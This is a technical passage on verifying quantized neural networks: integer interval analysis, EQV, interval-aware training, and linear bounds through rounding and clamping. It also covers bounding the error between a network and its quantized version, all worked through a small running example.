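The first bounds for networks quantized to several bits were intervals with integer endpoints rather than linear forms. Henzinger and colleagues computed one interval per neuron, layer by layer, from the input box to the output. This method does not track how neurons depend on each other, a limitation it shares with interval arithmetic over the reals, but it handles rounding and clamping without the approximation that linear forms need.

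### From one layer to the next

Suppose that each input xⱼ of a neuron lies between loⱼ and hiⱼ. The signs of the weights determine which ends give the largest and the smallest weighted sum, just as in concretization. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, compute the same two numbers from the centre mⱼ and the radius rⱼ (half the width) of each interval. The weighted sum then has

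- centre Σ wⱼmⱼ + b
- radius Σ |wⱼ|rⱼ

Bounding a layer takes two matrix products, about the work of running the network twice, and graphics processors do this quickly.

The next step is rounding, which is monotone: if a ≤ b, then round(a) ≤ round(b). A pre-activation between lo and hi therefore rounds to a value between round(lo) and round(hi). Clamping is monotone too, so the analysis applies both operations to the two ends:

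[lo, hi] → [clamp(round(lo), 0, C), clamp(round(hi), 0, C)]

Rounding loses no precision in this analysis. It widens the interval [1.4, 1.6] to [1, 2], for example, because the neuron outputs 1 at the lower end and 2 at the upper end. In the first hidden layer, every interval is the tightest possible because some corner of the input box produces each endpoint. The method loses precision only when a later layer combines several neurons and treats them as independent.

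The analysis must use the same rounding rule as the network. The networks of Henzinger and colleagues, for instance, round down. The running example rounds to the nearest integer, so analyzing it by rounding down would give an upper bound of 0.75 on an output that reaches 1.0. The activation function must also be monotone, as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are. Otherwise its largest value could lie inside the interval, and evaluating the function only at the two ends would miss it.

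### The quantized example

In the running example, x₁ has centre 9 and x₂ has centre 6, both with radius 3. The weighted sum 5x₁ − x₂ therefore has centre 39 and radius 18, and −3x₁ + 3x₂ has centre −9 and radius 18.

| Neuron | Weighted sum | Pre-activation (sum / 16) | Rounded | Clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 21 to 57 | 1.31 to 3.56 | [1, 4] | [1, 4] |
| h₂ | −27 to 9 | −1.69 to 0.56 | [−2, 1] | [0, 1] |

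Zhang and colleagues obtain the same hidden intervals. The output is (h₁ + 3h₂)/4, so interval analysis gives a lower bound of 1/4 = 0.25 and an upper bound of (4 + 3)/4 = 1.75. The exact range is 0.25 to 1.0, so the lower bound is exact, but the computed interval is twice as wide as the exact range.

As in the real-valued network, the excess comes from combining values that cannot occur together. The value h₁ = 4 occurs only at the inputs (12, 3) and (12, 4), and h₂ = 1 occurs only at (6, 9).

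Rounding the endpoints tightens the bounds a little. A linear form has no endpoints to round, so it must allow for rounding by adding half a unit above and subtracting half a unit below. If the interval analysis did the same and kept the fractions, it would bound h₁ by [0.81, 4.06] and h₂ by [0, 1.06], and the output interval would widen to [0.20, 1.81].

### The 2021 argument for intervals

Linear bounds were already standard for real-valued networks when Henzinger and colleagues presented their method in 2021. They chose intervals instead and gave two reasons, both based on the clamp. Its upper limit adds a second kink to each neuron, which makes linear abstractions less effective. The limit also caps every neuron's value, which bounds the error an analysis can accumulate.

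The first reason is easiest to see on a neuron whose range includes both kinks of the clamp function, such as one with C = 15 and a pre-activation a between −15 and 30, ignoring rounding. The lines 0.5a and 0.5a + 7.5 enclose the clamp function. They are only 7.5 apart, so they describe the output well if later layers can use its dependence on a. But over the whole range they allow values from −7.5 to 22.5, while the plain interval is 0 to 15. The upper bound exceeds 15 because a single line can't follow both the slope and the flat part above it.

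The second reason is that interval widths can grow quickly with depth. Suppose that every neuron sums 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.25 or −0.25 after scaling. A width of 1 at the input becomes 25 in the first layer, and with ReLU alone it can become 625 in the second and 15,625 in the third. A clamp at 15 limits every neuron's interval to a width of 15, but it doesn't restore any precision. An interval from 0 to 15 contains every value a clamped neuron can output, so it gives no information about a particular neuron.

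Lechner and colleagues later made a similar case against linear relaxations, but blamed the steps in the activation function rather than its second kink.

The clamp by definition keeps interval bounds between 0 and C, but this doesn't favour intervals in particular, because a linear analysis can also cut off its numeric bounds at 0 and C. Whether linear abstractions are less effective on quantized networks depends on the networks, so that claim needs an experiment that runs both analyses on the same ones. Henzinger and colleagues did not run one. Zhang and colleagues later compared the two approaches for bounding quantization error. Intervals did better on some 4-bit networks, and linear bounds did better on the same networks at 8 and 10 bits, at least for small input regions.

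The 2021 experiments show that intervals help an exact solver. On a 6-bit MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, the solver answered 318 of 391 robustness questions with all of the proposed improvements and 107 without the interval analysis. Nearly all of the benefit came from using the intervals to remove cases of the clamp that could never occur. Without that step, the solver answered only 88 questions. Using the intervals to store each variable in as few bits as possible made almost no difference, since the solver still answered 315 questions without it.

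### EQV and the arithmetic of PyTorch

The networks in these experiments use a simple number format. PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, has a more general one, and Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, built a verifier for it called EQV. In PyTorch's scheme, a real number γ becomes the integer

q = round(γ/s + z)

The scale s can be any positive real number instead of a power of two. The zero point z is the integer that represents 0, so ReLU takes the maximum of a value and z. Each layer rounds and clamps its scaled sum as before, then applies ReLU. The clamp and ReLU are together equivalent to one clamp with a higher lower limit.

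EQV searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then computes bounds, and passes any cases still undecided to an exact integer-programming solver. To compute the bounds, Huang and colleagues added two operations to Marabou, a verifier for real-valued networks that computes each neuron's interval with convex polyhedra. They call this stage interval analysis, but it differs from the method described above.

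- For rounding, they bound round(a) above by a + 0.5 and below by a − 0.5 + ε. The small constant ε expresses that ties round up.
- For clamping, they use two ReLUs. With limits 0 and C, clamp(v) = C − ReLU(C − ReLU(v)).

For v = 20 and C = 15, the inner ReLU gives 20, the outer one gives 0, and the result is 15. This identity lets Marabou reuse its existing ReLU bounds. But a neuron whose range includes both kinks needs two approximations in a row, in addition to the allowance for rounding.

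Huang and colleagues tested the bounds on MNIST classifiers, with 100 test images per network and a limit of 300 seconds per image. Each pixel could change by up to r. The table gives the number of timeouts for the integer-programming solver without the bounds, then with them.

| Network | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 12 | r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 100 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 7 | 31 → 36 | 57 → 60 |
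| 3 hidden layers of 100 | 95 → 8 | 100 → 78 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 |
| 2 hidden layers of 256 | 67 → 11 | 99 → 62 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 99 |
| 2 hidden layers of 512 | 97 → 16 | 100 → 89 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 94 → 0 | 84 → 5 | 70 → 11 | 46 → 11 |

With the bounds, the solver can easily answer most queries at r = 4, which it could rarely answer without them. For larger r, the bounds help little on the fully connected networks, and on the smallest network they only add to the running time. Some of this is unavoidable because no sound bound can prove a false property, and at r = 16 EQV found counterexamples for 57% of the images on the smallest network. On the network with two layers of 512 neurons, loose bounds are a more likely cause. With 30 minutes per image, EQV proved 88% of the images robust at r = 4 but only 16% at r = 8, where it found counterexamples for 2%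 and left 82% undecided.

The results also bear on the 2021 argument. EQV's bounds, which rely on linear approximations of the clamp, clearly help on quantized networks. But Huang and colleagues didn't run plain integer intervals for comparison, so the table can't show whether the polyhedra justified the extra computation.

### Training networks so that intervals suffice

Lechner and colleagues propose quantization-aware interval bound propagation, which trains a quantized network to have tight output intervals so that plain interval analysis can prove it robust afterwards.

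Interval analysis proves robustness for an image when the lower bound of the correct class is above the upper bound of every other class. The training loss adds up the amounts by which the other classes' upper bounds exceed that lower bound. If the correct class has a lower bound of 5 and two other classes have upper bounds of 7 and 4, the loss is 2. Gradient descent can't reduce this loss directly, because the derivative of rounding is 0 almost everywhere. Training therefore rounds as usual when it computes the bounds, but treats the derivative of rounding as 1 when it updates the weights, a common method called the straight-through estimator. The input boxes start with radius 0 and grow to radius 4 during training.

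The researchers trained 8-bit convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They compared the share of test images they proved robust with the 2021 solver's results.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Proved robust, radius 1 | Proved robust, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2021 solver | 97.1% | 99% | 53% |
| MNIST, interval training | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
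| Fashion-MNIST, 2021 solver | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
| Fashion-MNIST, interval training | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

The solver's 99% exceeds the network's accuracy because Henzinger and colleagues checked only some of the test images. The comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's effect, since the networks also differ in size, precision and training. The solver also answered only 56% of the MNIST questions at radius 4, so its 53% reflects time limits more than that network's robustness. Still, the new method handled larger networks with a limit of 20 seconds per image.

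When interval analysis is inconclusive for an image, Lechner and colleagues search for an attack. If they find none, they split the box in half along its widest side and analyse each half. The procedure must end with a correct answer, because the box contains finitely many integer points and interval analysis is exact on a single point. In the running example, the first split separates x₁ = 6 to 9 from x₁ = 10 to 12 and lowers the upper bound on the output from 1.75 to 1.5. Five splits, the last of which isolates the input (6, 9), are enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1.0.

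Splitting contributed little in the experiments, so most of the gain came from training. At radius 4, splitting reduced the share of undecided images from 3.51% to 3.47% on MNIST and from 19.23% to 18.51% on Fashion-MNIST.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, that training did not produce a network that was both accurate and provably robust. With the weakest penalty on large weights, the network reached 83.1% accuracy, but the analysis proved none of the images robust. With the strongest, it proved 22.4% robust at radius 4, but accuracy dropped to 30.0%. Larger networks were also accurate but not provably robust, even on MNIST. Lechner and colleagues traced this to the clamp. Many hidden intervals had endpoints at the limits of the integer range, even though the neurons' actual values did not lie there. The clamp is flat at those limits, so training received no gradient. The clamp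 therefore keeps interval errors from growing without limit but also prevents training from reducing them. Lechner and colleagues suggest choosing the integer range to fit the intervals rather than the actual values.

Later work on bounding quantized networks has mostly moved away from plain intervals. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no symbolic analysis for quantized networks existed. They used the 2021 intervals as their baseline and developed linear bounds to replace them. Debbas and colleagues, who use zonotopes, treat the 2022 work as the state of the art for quantization error and think exact solvers need too much computation to scale.

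## Linear bounds through rounding and clamping

Zhang and colleagues obtained their linear bounds by extending DeepPoly to quantized arithmetic. They kept back-substitution and the ReLU rule unchanged, but added an allowance for rounding in weighted sums and a separate rule for the upper limit C.

### Three nodes for each hidden neuron

DeepPoly splits a real-valued neuron into two nodes. Zhang and colleagues split a quantized neuron with pre-activation a into three:

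- r = round(a), the rounded sum
- p = max(r, 0), the ReLU
- h = min(p, C), the upper limit

Taking the maximum of a value and 0, and then the minimum of the result and C, clamps the value to [0, C], so h is the neuron's output. The next layer takes only h as input.

The extra node adds little work to back-substitution. Replacing r takes the most computation because its forms contain every neuron of the previous layer. The nodes p and h each depend on a single variable, so replacing them only rescales one coefficient and changes the constant.

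### The rule for rounding

Rounding to the nearest integer moves a number by at most one half. For every pre-activation a,

a − 0.5 ≤ round(a) ≤ a + 0.5

The rounded value r differs from the scaled weighted sum a by at most 0.5, so its lower form is a − 0.5 and its upper form is a + 0.5. This inequality is the whole soundness proof, and it holds however the network rounds ties. A network that rounds down, like those of Henzinger and colleagues, would need a − 1 and a instead.

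For lines with slope 1, offsets of half a unit are usually the smallest possible. At a = 2.5, r jumps from 2 to 3, so it is almost half a unit below a just before the jump and almost half a unit above a just after it. Neither offset can shrink if the range of a contains such a jump in its interior.

The rule is looser than necessary when the range contains no jump. For example, a pre-activation between 0.8 and 1.2 always rounds to 1, but the two linear bounds allow any value from 0.3 to 1.7.

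### The rule for the upper limit

Suppose that p lies between l and u. There are three cases for h = min(p, C).

1. If l ≥ C, the output is always C. Both forms and both numbers are C.
2. If u ≤ C, the limit has no effect. The forms and numbers of h are those of p.
3. If l < C < u, the kink lies inside the range and the analysis uses a relaxation.

In the mixed case, the lower line is the chord that joins the two ends of the graph, (l, l) and (u, C). Its slope is s = (C − l)/(u − l), which lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the lower form is

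h ≥ l + s · (p − l)

The upper form is either h ≤ C or h ≤ p. As in DeepPoly, the analysis picks the line that leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Both areas are triangles:

- ½ · (C − l) · (u − l) for h ≤ C
- ½ · (u − C) · (u − l) for h ≤ p

The upper form is the constant C when the range of p extends further above C than below it, and p when the range extends further below. For example, with C = 15 and p between 6 and 18, the chord is 0.75p + 1.5. The area between the chord and the candidate upper form is 54 for the constant and 18 for p, so the upper form is h ≤ p. If p could reach 30, the areas would be 108 and 180, and the upper form would be h ≤ 15.

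All three cases are sound. In case 1, p is at least C, so the minimum is C. In case 2, p is at most C, so the minimum is p. In case 3, both upper lines are valid because a minimum never exceeds either of its arguments. The lower line can be checked separately on each side of the kink.

- If p ≤ C, then h = p, and h minus the chord is (1 − s)(p − l). Neither factor is negative.
- If p ≥ C, then h = C. The chord can also be written as C − s(u − p), so the difference is s(u − p), which isn't negative either.

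This argument shows that the lines enclose the function. Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about the rule's stored numbers, which must cover every value that the forms allow. The chord is never below l for p in the range, so l can be the lower number. The upper number is C if the upper form is constant and u if it is p. In the second case, the analysis stores a number greater than C for a neuron that can never exceed C. Similarly, at the other kink, DeepPoly can store a negative lower number for a ReLU, whose output is never negative.

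The resemblance is exact because min(p, C) = C − ReLU(C − p). Applying DeepPoly's ReLU rule to C − p, which ranges from C − u to C − l, turns the rule's upper line into the chord and its lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 into h ≤ C and h ≤ p. The area comparison also carries over. EQV, the verifier by Huang and colleagues, uses the same identity, so it would produce the same lines if it used DeepPoly's ReLU rule. The identity also implies that h ≤ λp + (1 − λ)C is a valid upper bound for any λ between 0 and 1, which would allow a slope search like α-CROWN's.

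### When a range contains both kinks

Treating ReLU and the upper limit as separate nodes loses precision when both are unstable. For the earlier neuron with C = 15 and a pre-activation a between −15 and 30, the output without rounding lies between the lines 0.5a and 0.5a + 7.5, which are 7.5 apart.

The ReLU rule gives p the upper form ⅔a + 10 and the lower form a, with stored numbers −15 and 30. The rule for the upper limit then uses the chord ⅔p − 5 and the upper form p. Substituting back to a yields

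⅔a − 5 ≤ h ≤ ⅔a + 10

These lines are 15 apart, twice the distance of the direct pair. Part of the lost precision comes from the stored numeric lower bound of −15 for p. The output of a ReLU is never negative, so 0 is also a sound lower bound. Using 0 changes the chord to 0.5p and the lower form to 0.5a, as in the direct pair. The upper form is still looser than the direct one for large a.

Debbas and colleagues object to separate treatment for the same reason, and handle rounding and clamping with one joint rule for zonotopes.

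### The quantized example, step by step

The running example computes r₁ = round(a₁) and r₂ = round(a₂), where a₁ = (5x₁ − x₂)/16 and a₂ = (−3x₁ + 3x₂)/16. The input x₁ ranges from 6 to 12, x₂ ranges from 3 to 9, and C = 15.

The range of r₁ follows from its two forms. The upper form, a₁ + 0.5, has a positive coefficient on x₁ and a negative one on x₂, so its maximum is at x₁ = 12 and x₂ = 3, where it equals 57/16 + 0.5 = 4.0625. The lower form, a₁ − 0.5, has its minimum at x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 9, where it equals 21/16 − 0.5 = 0.8125.

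For r₂ the signs are reversed. The upper form is largest at x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 9, where it equals 9/16 + 0.5 = 1.0625. The lower form is smallest at x₁ = 12 and x₂ = 3, where it equals −27/16 − 0.5 = −2.1875. Zhang and colleagues list the same ranges. (One later line in their appendix gives 3.0625 instead of 4.0625 for r₁, evidently a misprint.)

| Node | Lower form | Upper form | Lower number | Upper number |
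|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | a₁ − 0.5 | a₁ + 0.5 | 0.8125 | 4.0625 |
| p₁ | r₁ | r₁ | 0.8125 | 4.0625 |
| h₁ | p₁ | p₁ | 0.8125 | 4.0625 |
| r₂ | a₂ − 0.5 | a₂ + 0.5 | −2.1875 | 1.0625 |
| p₂ | 0 | (17/52)(r₂ + 2.1875) | 0 | 1.0625 |
| h₂ | p₂ | p₂ | 0 | 1.0625 |

The first neuron is always active. The second is unstable, and its upper line has slope 1.0625/3.25 = 17/52 ≈ 0.327. Its range extends further below zero than above, so the lower line has slope 0. Both neurons stay well below the upper limit of 15, so it has no effect.

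Zhang and colleagues then compare the quantized network with the original, but don't give a range for the quantized output alone. We calculated the output bounds in the rest of this section ourselves.

The output is y = 0.25h₁ + 0.75h₂. Both coefficients are positive, so the upper bound uses the upper forms of h₁ and h₂, and then those of p₁ and p₂:

y ≤ 0.25r₁ + 0.75 · (17/52)(r₂ + 2.1875)

y ≤ 0.25r₁ + 0.2452r₂ + 0.5364

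The coefficients of r₁ and r₂ are positive too, so each rounded sum is replaced by its pre-activation plus 0.5:

y ≤ 0.25a₁ + 0.2452a₂ + 0.7840

Writing out the pre-activations and collecting terms gives

y ≤ (0.0781 − 0.0460)x₁ + (−0.0156 + 0.0460)x₂ + 0.7840

y ≤ 0.0322x₁ + 0.0303x₂ + 0.7840

Both coefficients are positive in the last line. At x₁ = 12 and x₂ = 9, the form equals 1.443.

The lower bound uses the lower forms. The second neuron contributes 0, and the first contributes a quarter of a₁ − 0.5:

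y ≥ 0.25(a₁ − 0.5) = 0.0781x₁ − 0.0156x₂ − 0.125

This lower bound uses the minimum of x₁, 6, because its coefficient is positive, and the maximum of x₂, 9, because its coefficient is negative. The result is 0.203. If the output weight of h₂ were negative, the bound would use the upper form of h₂, including the added half unit, instead of the lower form.

The linear bounds on the output are therefore 0.203 and 1.443. Interval analysis gives 0.25 and 1.75, and the exact range is 0.25 to 1.0. As in the real-valued network, the linear upper bound is tighter than the interval one because the effects of x₁ on the two neurons partly cancel.

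The half unit is necessary for soundness. Without it, the same calculation would give a lower bound of 21/64 (about 0.328), but the network outputs 0.25 at (6, 7).

At the corner that produces the upper bound, (12, 9), the network's output is 0.75. The first neuron equals 3 there and the second equals 0, but their upper forms give 3.69 and 0.69. After weighting, the second neuron accounts for three quarters of the 0.693 gap between the bound and the output.

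The mixed case of the upper-limit rule needs a smaller C. Suppose the hidden neurons had only two bits, so that C = 3. The exact output range is still 0.25 to 1.0, because the largest output, at (6, 9), comes from h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1. Interval analysis now limits h₁ to 3, which lowers its upper bound on the output from 1.75 to 1.5.

The linear upper bound stays at 1.443. The range of p₁ extends 2.19 below 3 and 1.06 above it, so the area rule gives h₁ ≤ p₁, which does not use the limit of 3. Using h₁ ≤ 3 instead would raise the bound to 1.547, because x₁ would no longer cancel. The lower bound doesn't change either, since the chord touches the graph at the lower end of the range. In this variant, the upper bound from linear forms is only 0.057 tighter than the one from intervals, down from 0.307. This is consistent with the 2021 argument that the clamp favours intervals, though an example with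 two neurons only illustrates it.

### Tightening the bounds to whole numbers

A rounded sum is an integer, so we can round its stored numeric bounds to integers too, the lower bound up and the upper bound down. For example, if r₁ is between 0.8125 and 4.0625, it must be between 1 and 4. Zhang and colleagues don't include this step in their rules. We added it, and the numbers below are also our own.

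In the example, r₁ now lies between 1 and 4 and r₂ between −2 and 1, the same ranges as in the interval analysis. When two analyses start from the same range for a pre-activation, adding the half unit and then tightening to whole numbers gives the same result as rounding the two ends, except at ties, where rounding the ends by the network's own rule may be tighter by one unit.

The forms of r₁ and r₂ don't change, but the ReLU rule uses the new range of r₂. The upper line of the second neuron becomes (r₂ + 2)/3, and the substitution is

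y ≤ 0.25r₁ + 0.75 · (r₂ + 2)/3 = 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5

y ≤ 0.25(a₁ + 0.5) + 0.25(a₂ + 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.25(a₁ + a₂) + 0.75

y ≤ (5x₁ − x₂ − 3x₁ + 3x₂)/64 + 0.75

y ≤ 0.03125(x₁ + x₂) + 0.75

At x₁ = 12 and x₂ = 9, this form equals 1.406.

The step is sound but needs a slightly different argument from the one Zhang and colleagues use. The upper form of r₂ still allows 1.0625, which is now outside the stored range, so the numbers no longer cover everything the forms allow. But the induction proof for back-substitution requires only that every value the network actually computes lie between its forms and between its numbers, and tightening removes only non-integer values.

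An improvement of 0.037 is modest, but tightening helps much more when it makes an unstable neuron stable. If a pre-activation lies between −0.4 and 6, its rounded value is never negative. However, the half unit extends the range to between −0.9 and 6.5, so the ReLU rule treats the neuron as unstable and uses a line that is 0.79 too high at the kink. Keeping only the integers in this range tightens it to between 0 and 6, and the ReLU then needs no relaxation. Similarly, at the upper limit, if C = 15 and the pre-activation reaches 15.3, the half unit extends the range to 15.8, but the largest integer in it is 15, so the limit has no effect.

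Debbas and colleagues use a similar restriction in the more computationally intensive version of their zonotope analysis. They round the two ends of the pre-activation's range and constrain the neuron's output to lie between the two rounded values. These constraints also apply to later calculations, whereas tightening a stored number affects only the lines that depend on it.

Tightening bounds to whole numbers also makes numerical errors more dangerous. If the correct upper bound is exactly 4 but a floating-point error makes it 3.9999999, tightening rounds it down to 3 and excludes 4, which the neuron may produce. An implementation should compute the bounds exactly or widen them by a safety margin before tightening them.

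### Why intervals still give the better lower bound

Tightening leaves the linear lower bound at 0.203, while interval analysis reaches the exact value of 0.25. Both analyses use 0 as the lower bound of h₂, so the difference must come from h₁.

The smallest pre-activation of the first neuron is 1.3125. Interval analysis rounds it to 1, a loss of 0.3125. The analysis constructs the linear form without using this minimum, so it has to subtract 0.5, the most that rounding can lose, which gives 0.8125. Tightening stores a lower bound of 1 for r₁, but back-substitution replaces r₁ with its linear form and never uses that bound. The difference between 1 and 0.8125 is 0.1875, and multiplying it by the output weight of 0.25 gives the difference of about 0.047 between the two output bounds.

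Linear forms compensate for the half unit when terms cancel, as they do in the upper bound. In the lower bound no terms can cancel, because the lower form of h₂ is 0 and only one neuron remains.

Even the best slope for h₂ does not raise the lower bound to 0.25. In the real-valued network, a slope of 3/28 gave the exact lower bound. Here the best slope is 1/9, which makes the two contributions of x₂ cancel and raises the bound from 0.203 to 0.208. The bound still includes the half-unit rounding allowance for h₁, and h₂ now adds its own.

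A simple remedy is to stop the substitution at h₁ and h₂ and insert their stored numbers. With whole numbers, this gives 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0 = 0.25. Both lower bounds are sound, so an analysis can compute both and keep the larger.

| Analysis | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact range | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Integer intervals | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Linear bounds | 0.203 | 1.443 | 1.240 |
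| Linear bounds with whole-number tightening | 0.203 | 1.406 | 1.203 |
| The same, combined with intervals | 0.25 | 1.406 | 1.156 |

The output is an unrounded weighted sum of integers with weights 1/4 and 3/4, so it must be a multiple of 0.25, and its upper bound can be lowered from 1.406 to 1.25. This helps in the example because the weights are coarse. With six fractional bits in the weights, the possible outputs of a network without biases would be 1/64 apart, and the bound would tighten by less than that.

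The two analyses differ most clearly when the input region is a single point. At (9, 6), interval analysis returns exactly 0.5, the network's output. The linear forms allow h₁ to lie anywhere between 1.9375 and 2.9375, so they place the output between 0.484 and 0.734.

This matters for methods that split the input region, because with the published linear rules, the splitting procedure of Lechner and colleagues could reach a single point and still not decide the property. This can be prevented by replacing both forms of r with a constant whenever the whole-number range of r contains only one integer. Debbas and colleagues include such a case in their joint rule.

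### How the rounding slack grows

The rounding slack of one neuron is half a unit on each side, and the weights of later layers determine how much of it reaches the output. Suppose that back-substitution has produced an upper bound of the form v + Σ cₖhₖ, and that the neurons hₖ are all active and below C. If cₖ is positive, the analysis replaces hₖ by aₖ + 0.5, which adds 0.5cₖ to the constant. If cₖ is negative, it uses aₖ − 0.5, and the product of two negative numbers again adds to the constant. In both cases, the bound rises by

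0.5 · |cₖ|

The lower bound falls by the corresponding amount, computed from its own coefficients. Slack from different neurons therefore never cancels, so each bound covers the case where every neuron rounds by half a unit in the least favourable direction on the same input.

For the last hidden layer, cₖ is an output weight. In the running example, the half units of h₁ and h₂ would contribute 0.125 and 0.375 if both neurons were active throughout the region.

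For a neuron in an earlier layer, the slack reaches the output along every path, scaled by the product of the absolute weights on that path. If an analysis bounds each path separately, the neuron contributes half the sum of these products. Back-substitution can give a tighter bound because it adds the signed products before taking the absolute value. Suppose two neurons in the second hidden layer both take h as input with weight 2, and the output subtracts one from the other. Bounded separately, the two paths would add 2 · 0.5 + 2 · 0.5 = 2 to the bound. With back-substitution, h has a coefficient of 0 after terms are collected, so its slack disappears, but the two second-layer neurons still add half a unit each.

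How much this helps depends on the signs of the weights. Suppose every neuron sums 100 inputs with scaled weights of 0.25 or −0.25, and all neurons are active and below C. The slack of the first hidden layer then adds 0.5 · 100 · 0.25 = 12.5 to the upper bound of each pre-activation in the second. For a pre-activation in the third layer, summing this slack over all paths gives 0.5 · 100 · 100 · 0.0625 = 312.5. If the signs are random, collecting terms reduces this to about 25 on average, although the second layer adds another 12.5. With C = 15, slack this large can make the bounds useless after two or three layers.

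Interval analysis also loses precision in such layers, but rounding affects it differently. Rounding can move each end of an interval outwards or inwards, so the interval can widen or narrow, while the gap between the linear bounds on a rounded sum always grows by a full unit.

An unstable neuron complicates the calculation. Its upper line has a slope below 1, which reduces the slack that passes through it. But the half units also widen the range of the neuron, which moves the line itself upwards. In the running example, leaving out all rounding slack would lower the upper bound from 1.443 to 1.008. The difference of 0.435 has three parts:

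- 0.125 is the half unit of the first neuron multiplied by its output weight.
- 0.123 is the half unit of the second neuron after passing through its upper line.
- 0.188 comes from the higher upper line, because r₂ has a wider range than a₂.

The indirect effect is thus the largest of the three. Whole-number tightening reduces this part and leaves the other two almost unchanged.

The half unit always has the same size in integers, but its real value depends on the precision of the hidden layer. One integer step represents 2^(−F_h), so half a step represents

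2^(−F_h − 1)

Removing a fractional bit doubles this value. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used hidden neurons with Q total bits and Q − 2 fractional bits, which gives the following sizes.

| Total bits | Fractional bits | Half a unit as a real value | Share of the range from 0 to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.125 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.031 | 0.79% |
| 8 | 6 | 0.0078 | 0.20% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.0020 | 0.05% |

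The scaled weights between hidden layers approximate the original network's weights at every precision, so the amplification along the paths stays roughly the same. The slack at the output therefore shrinks about fourfold with each row of the table. Quantized weights and biases add no slack of their own, because the analysis uses their exact integer values.

If the total number of bits stays fixed, removing a fractional bit doubles both the real value of the slack and the largest value that a neuron can represent. The slack therefore remains the same share of the neuron's range, 0.5/C, and this share shrinks only if the total number of bits increases.

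Zhang and colleagues introduced linear forms partly because rounding errors accumulated in the interval version of their difference analysis. Linear forms gave weaker results on some 4-bit networks, which they attribute to rounding slack that grows from layer to layer. The derivation supports both observations. Linear forms let some slack from earlier layers cancel, but every hidden layer adds new slack, and each half unit is 64 times as large at 4 bits as at 10 bits.

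## Bounding the difference between a network and its quantized version

Zhang and colleagues used linear bounds on a quantized network as a step towards bounding how far its output can be from the original network's. Their tool, QEBVerif, computes such a bound over an input region. Anyone who has already tested or verified the original network can use this bound to carry results over to the quantized version.

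### The quantization error bound

Write N for the original network, N̂ for the quantized one and x̂ for an integer input. A number ε is a quantization error bound for an input region if every x̂ in the region satisfies

|2^(−F_h) · N̂(x̂) − N(x)| < ε

The power of two converts the quantized output to the original scale, and x is the real input corresponding to x̂ (x = x̂/15 in the running example). If a network has several outputs, the inequality must hold for each. For classifiers, Zhang and colleagues check only the score of the class that the original network predicts at the centre of the region.

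The running example with radius 1 illustrates the definition. The largest error is 0.067, at the centre (9, 6), so any larger ε is a valid bound. This assumes that 2.5 rounds up. If it rounds down, the error at (9, 5) is 0.071. With quantized weights but real-valued neurons, the largest error would be only 0.044, so an analysis that ignores the rounding of neurons can return a bound that is too small.

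With radius 3, running both networks on all 49 inputs shows that the quantized output minus the original output ranges from −0.1522 to 0.0020. The extremes occur at the neighbouring inputs (6, 8) and (6, 9).

### Why subtracting two output intervals is too loose

The simplest approach is to bound each network separately and subtract the results. DeepPoly bounds the original output between 0.108 and 0.327. Integer intervals bound the quantized output between 0.0625 and 0.4375 on the original scale. The difference therefore lies between 0.0625 − 0.327 = −0.264 and 0.4375 − 0.108 = 0.330. This interval is nearly four times as wide as the exact one.

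Tighter bounds on the two networks would not solve the problem, because subtracting even their exact output ranges gives −0.214 to 0.126, more than twice as wide as the exact range of the difference. Subtraction pairs the largest output of one network with the smallest output of the other, although these occur at different inputs. It would give a possible difference of up to 0.219 between the original network and an identical copy.

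Paulsen, Wang and Wang avoided much of this loss in *ReluDiff* (2020), a method for comparing two ReLU networks with the same structure. ReluDiff pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and bounds their difference layer by layer, so whatever the networks have in common cancels within each layer before it can add up. Paulsen and colleagues compared ReluDiff with DeepPoly and ReluVal, two verifiers for single networks, which they ran on a combined network that computes the difference.

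ReluDiff and its successor NeuroDiff can compare a network with a version whose weights are quantized, but they have no rules for rounded and clamped neurons. QEBVerif adds those rules. It has two variants, which differ in how they bound the difference between two weighted sums.

### The interval variant

QEBVerif first computes a range for every neuron, using DeepPoly for the original network and integer intervals for the quantized one. It then moves forward through both networks together and computes a difference interval for each pair of neurons.

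Write v for the value of an original neuron, ṽ for the value of its quantized counterpart on the original scale, and d = ṽ − v for their difference. The original weights are w and the quantized ones w̃, also on the original scale. For one product,

w̃ṽ − wv = w̃(ṽ − v) + (w̃ − w)v

Summing over all inputs of a neuron and adding the biases and the rounding gives the difference of the pre-activations:

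Σ w̃ⱼdⱼ + Σ (w̃ⱼ − wⱼ)vⱼ + (b̃ − b) ± 2^(−F_h − 1)

The first sum is the error carried over from the previous layer. The second is new error from quantizing the weights, and it is small when w̃ is close to w. The last term allows for rounding error of up to half a unit, which is 0.125 in the running example. The output layer uses the same formula without this term.

In the example, the mismatch between x̂/16 and x̂/15 makes the input differences −x₁/240 and −x₂/240, which lie in [−0.05, −0.025] and [−0.0375, −0.0125]. The formula for the first hidden neuron is

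1.25d₁ − 0.25d₂ + 0.05u₁ − 0.05u₂ ± 0.125

Inserting the ends of the ranges gives the interval [−0.194, 0.133]. Subtracting the two neurons' ranges would give [−0.67, 0.64], four times as wide. Rounding accounts for about three quarters of the remaining width. The same calculation for the second hidden neuron gives [−0.204, 0.123].

### From pre-activations to outputs

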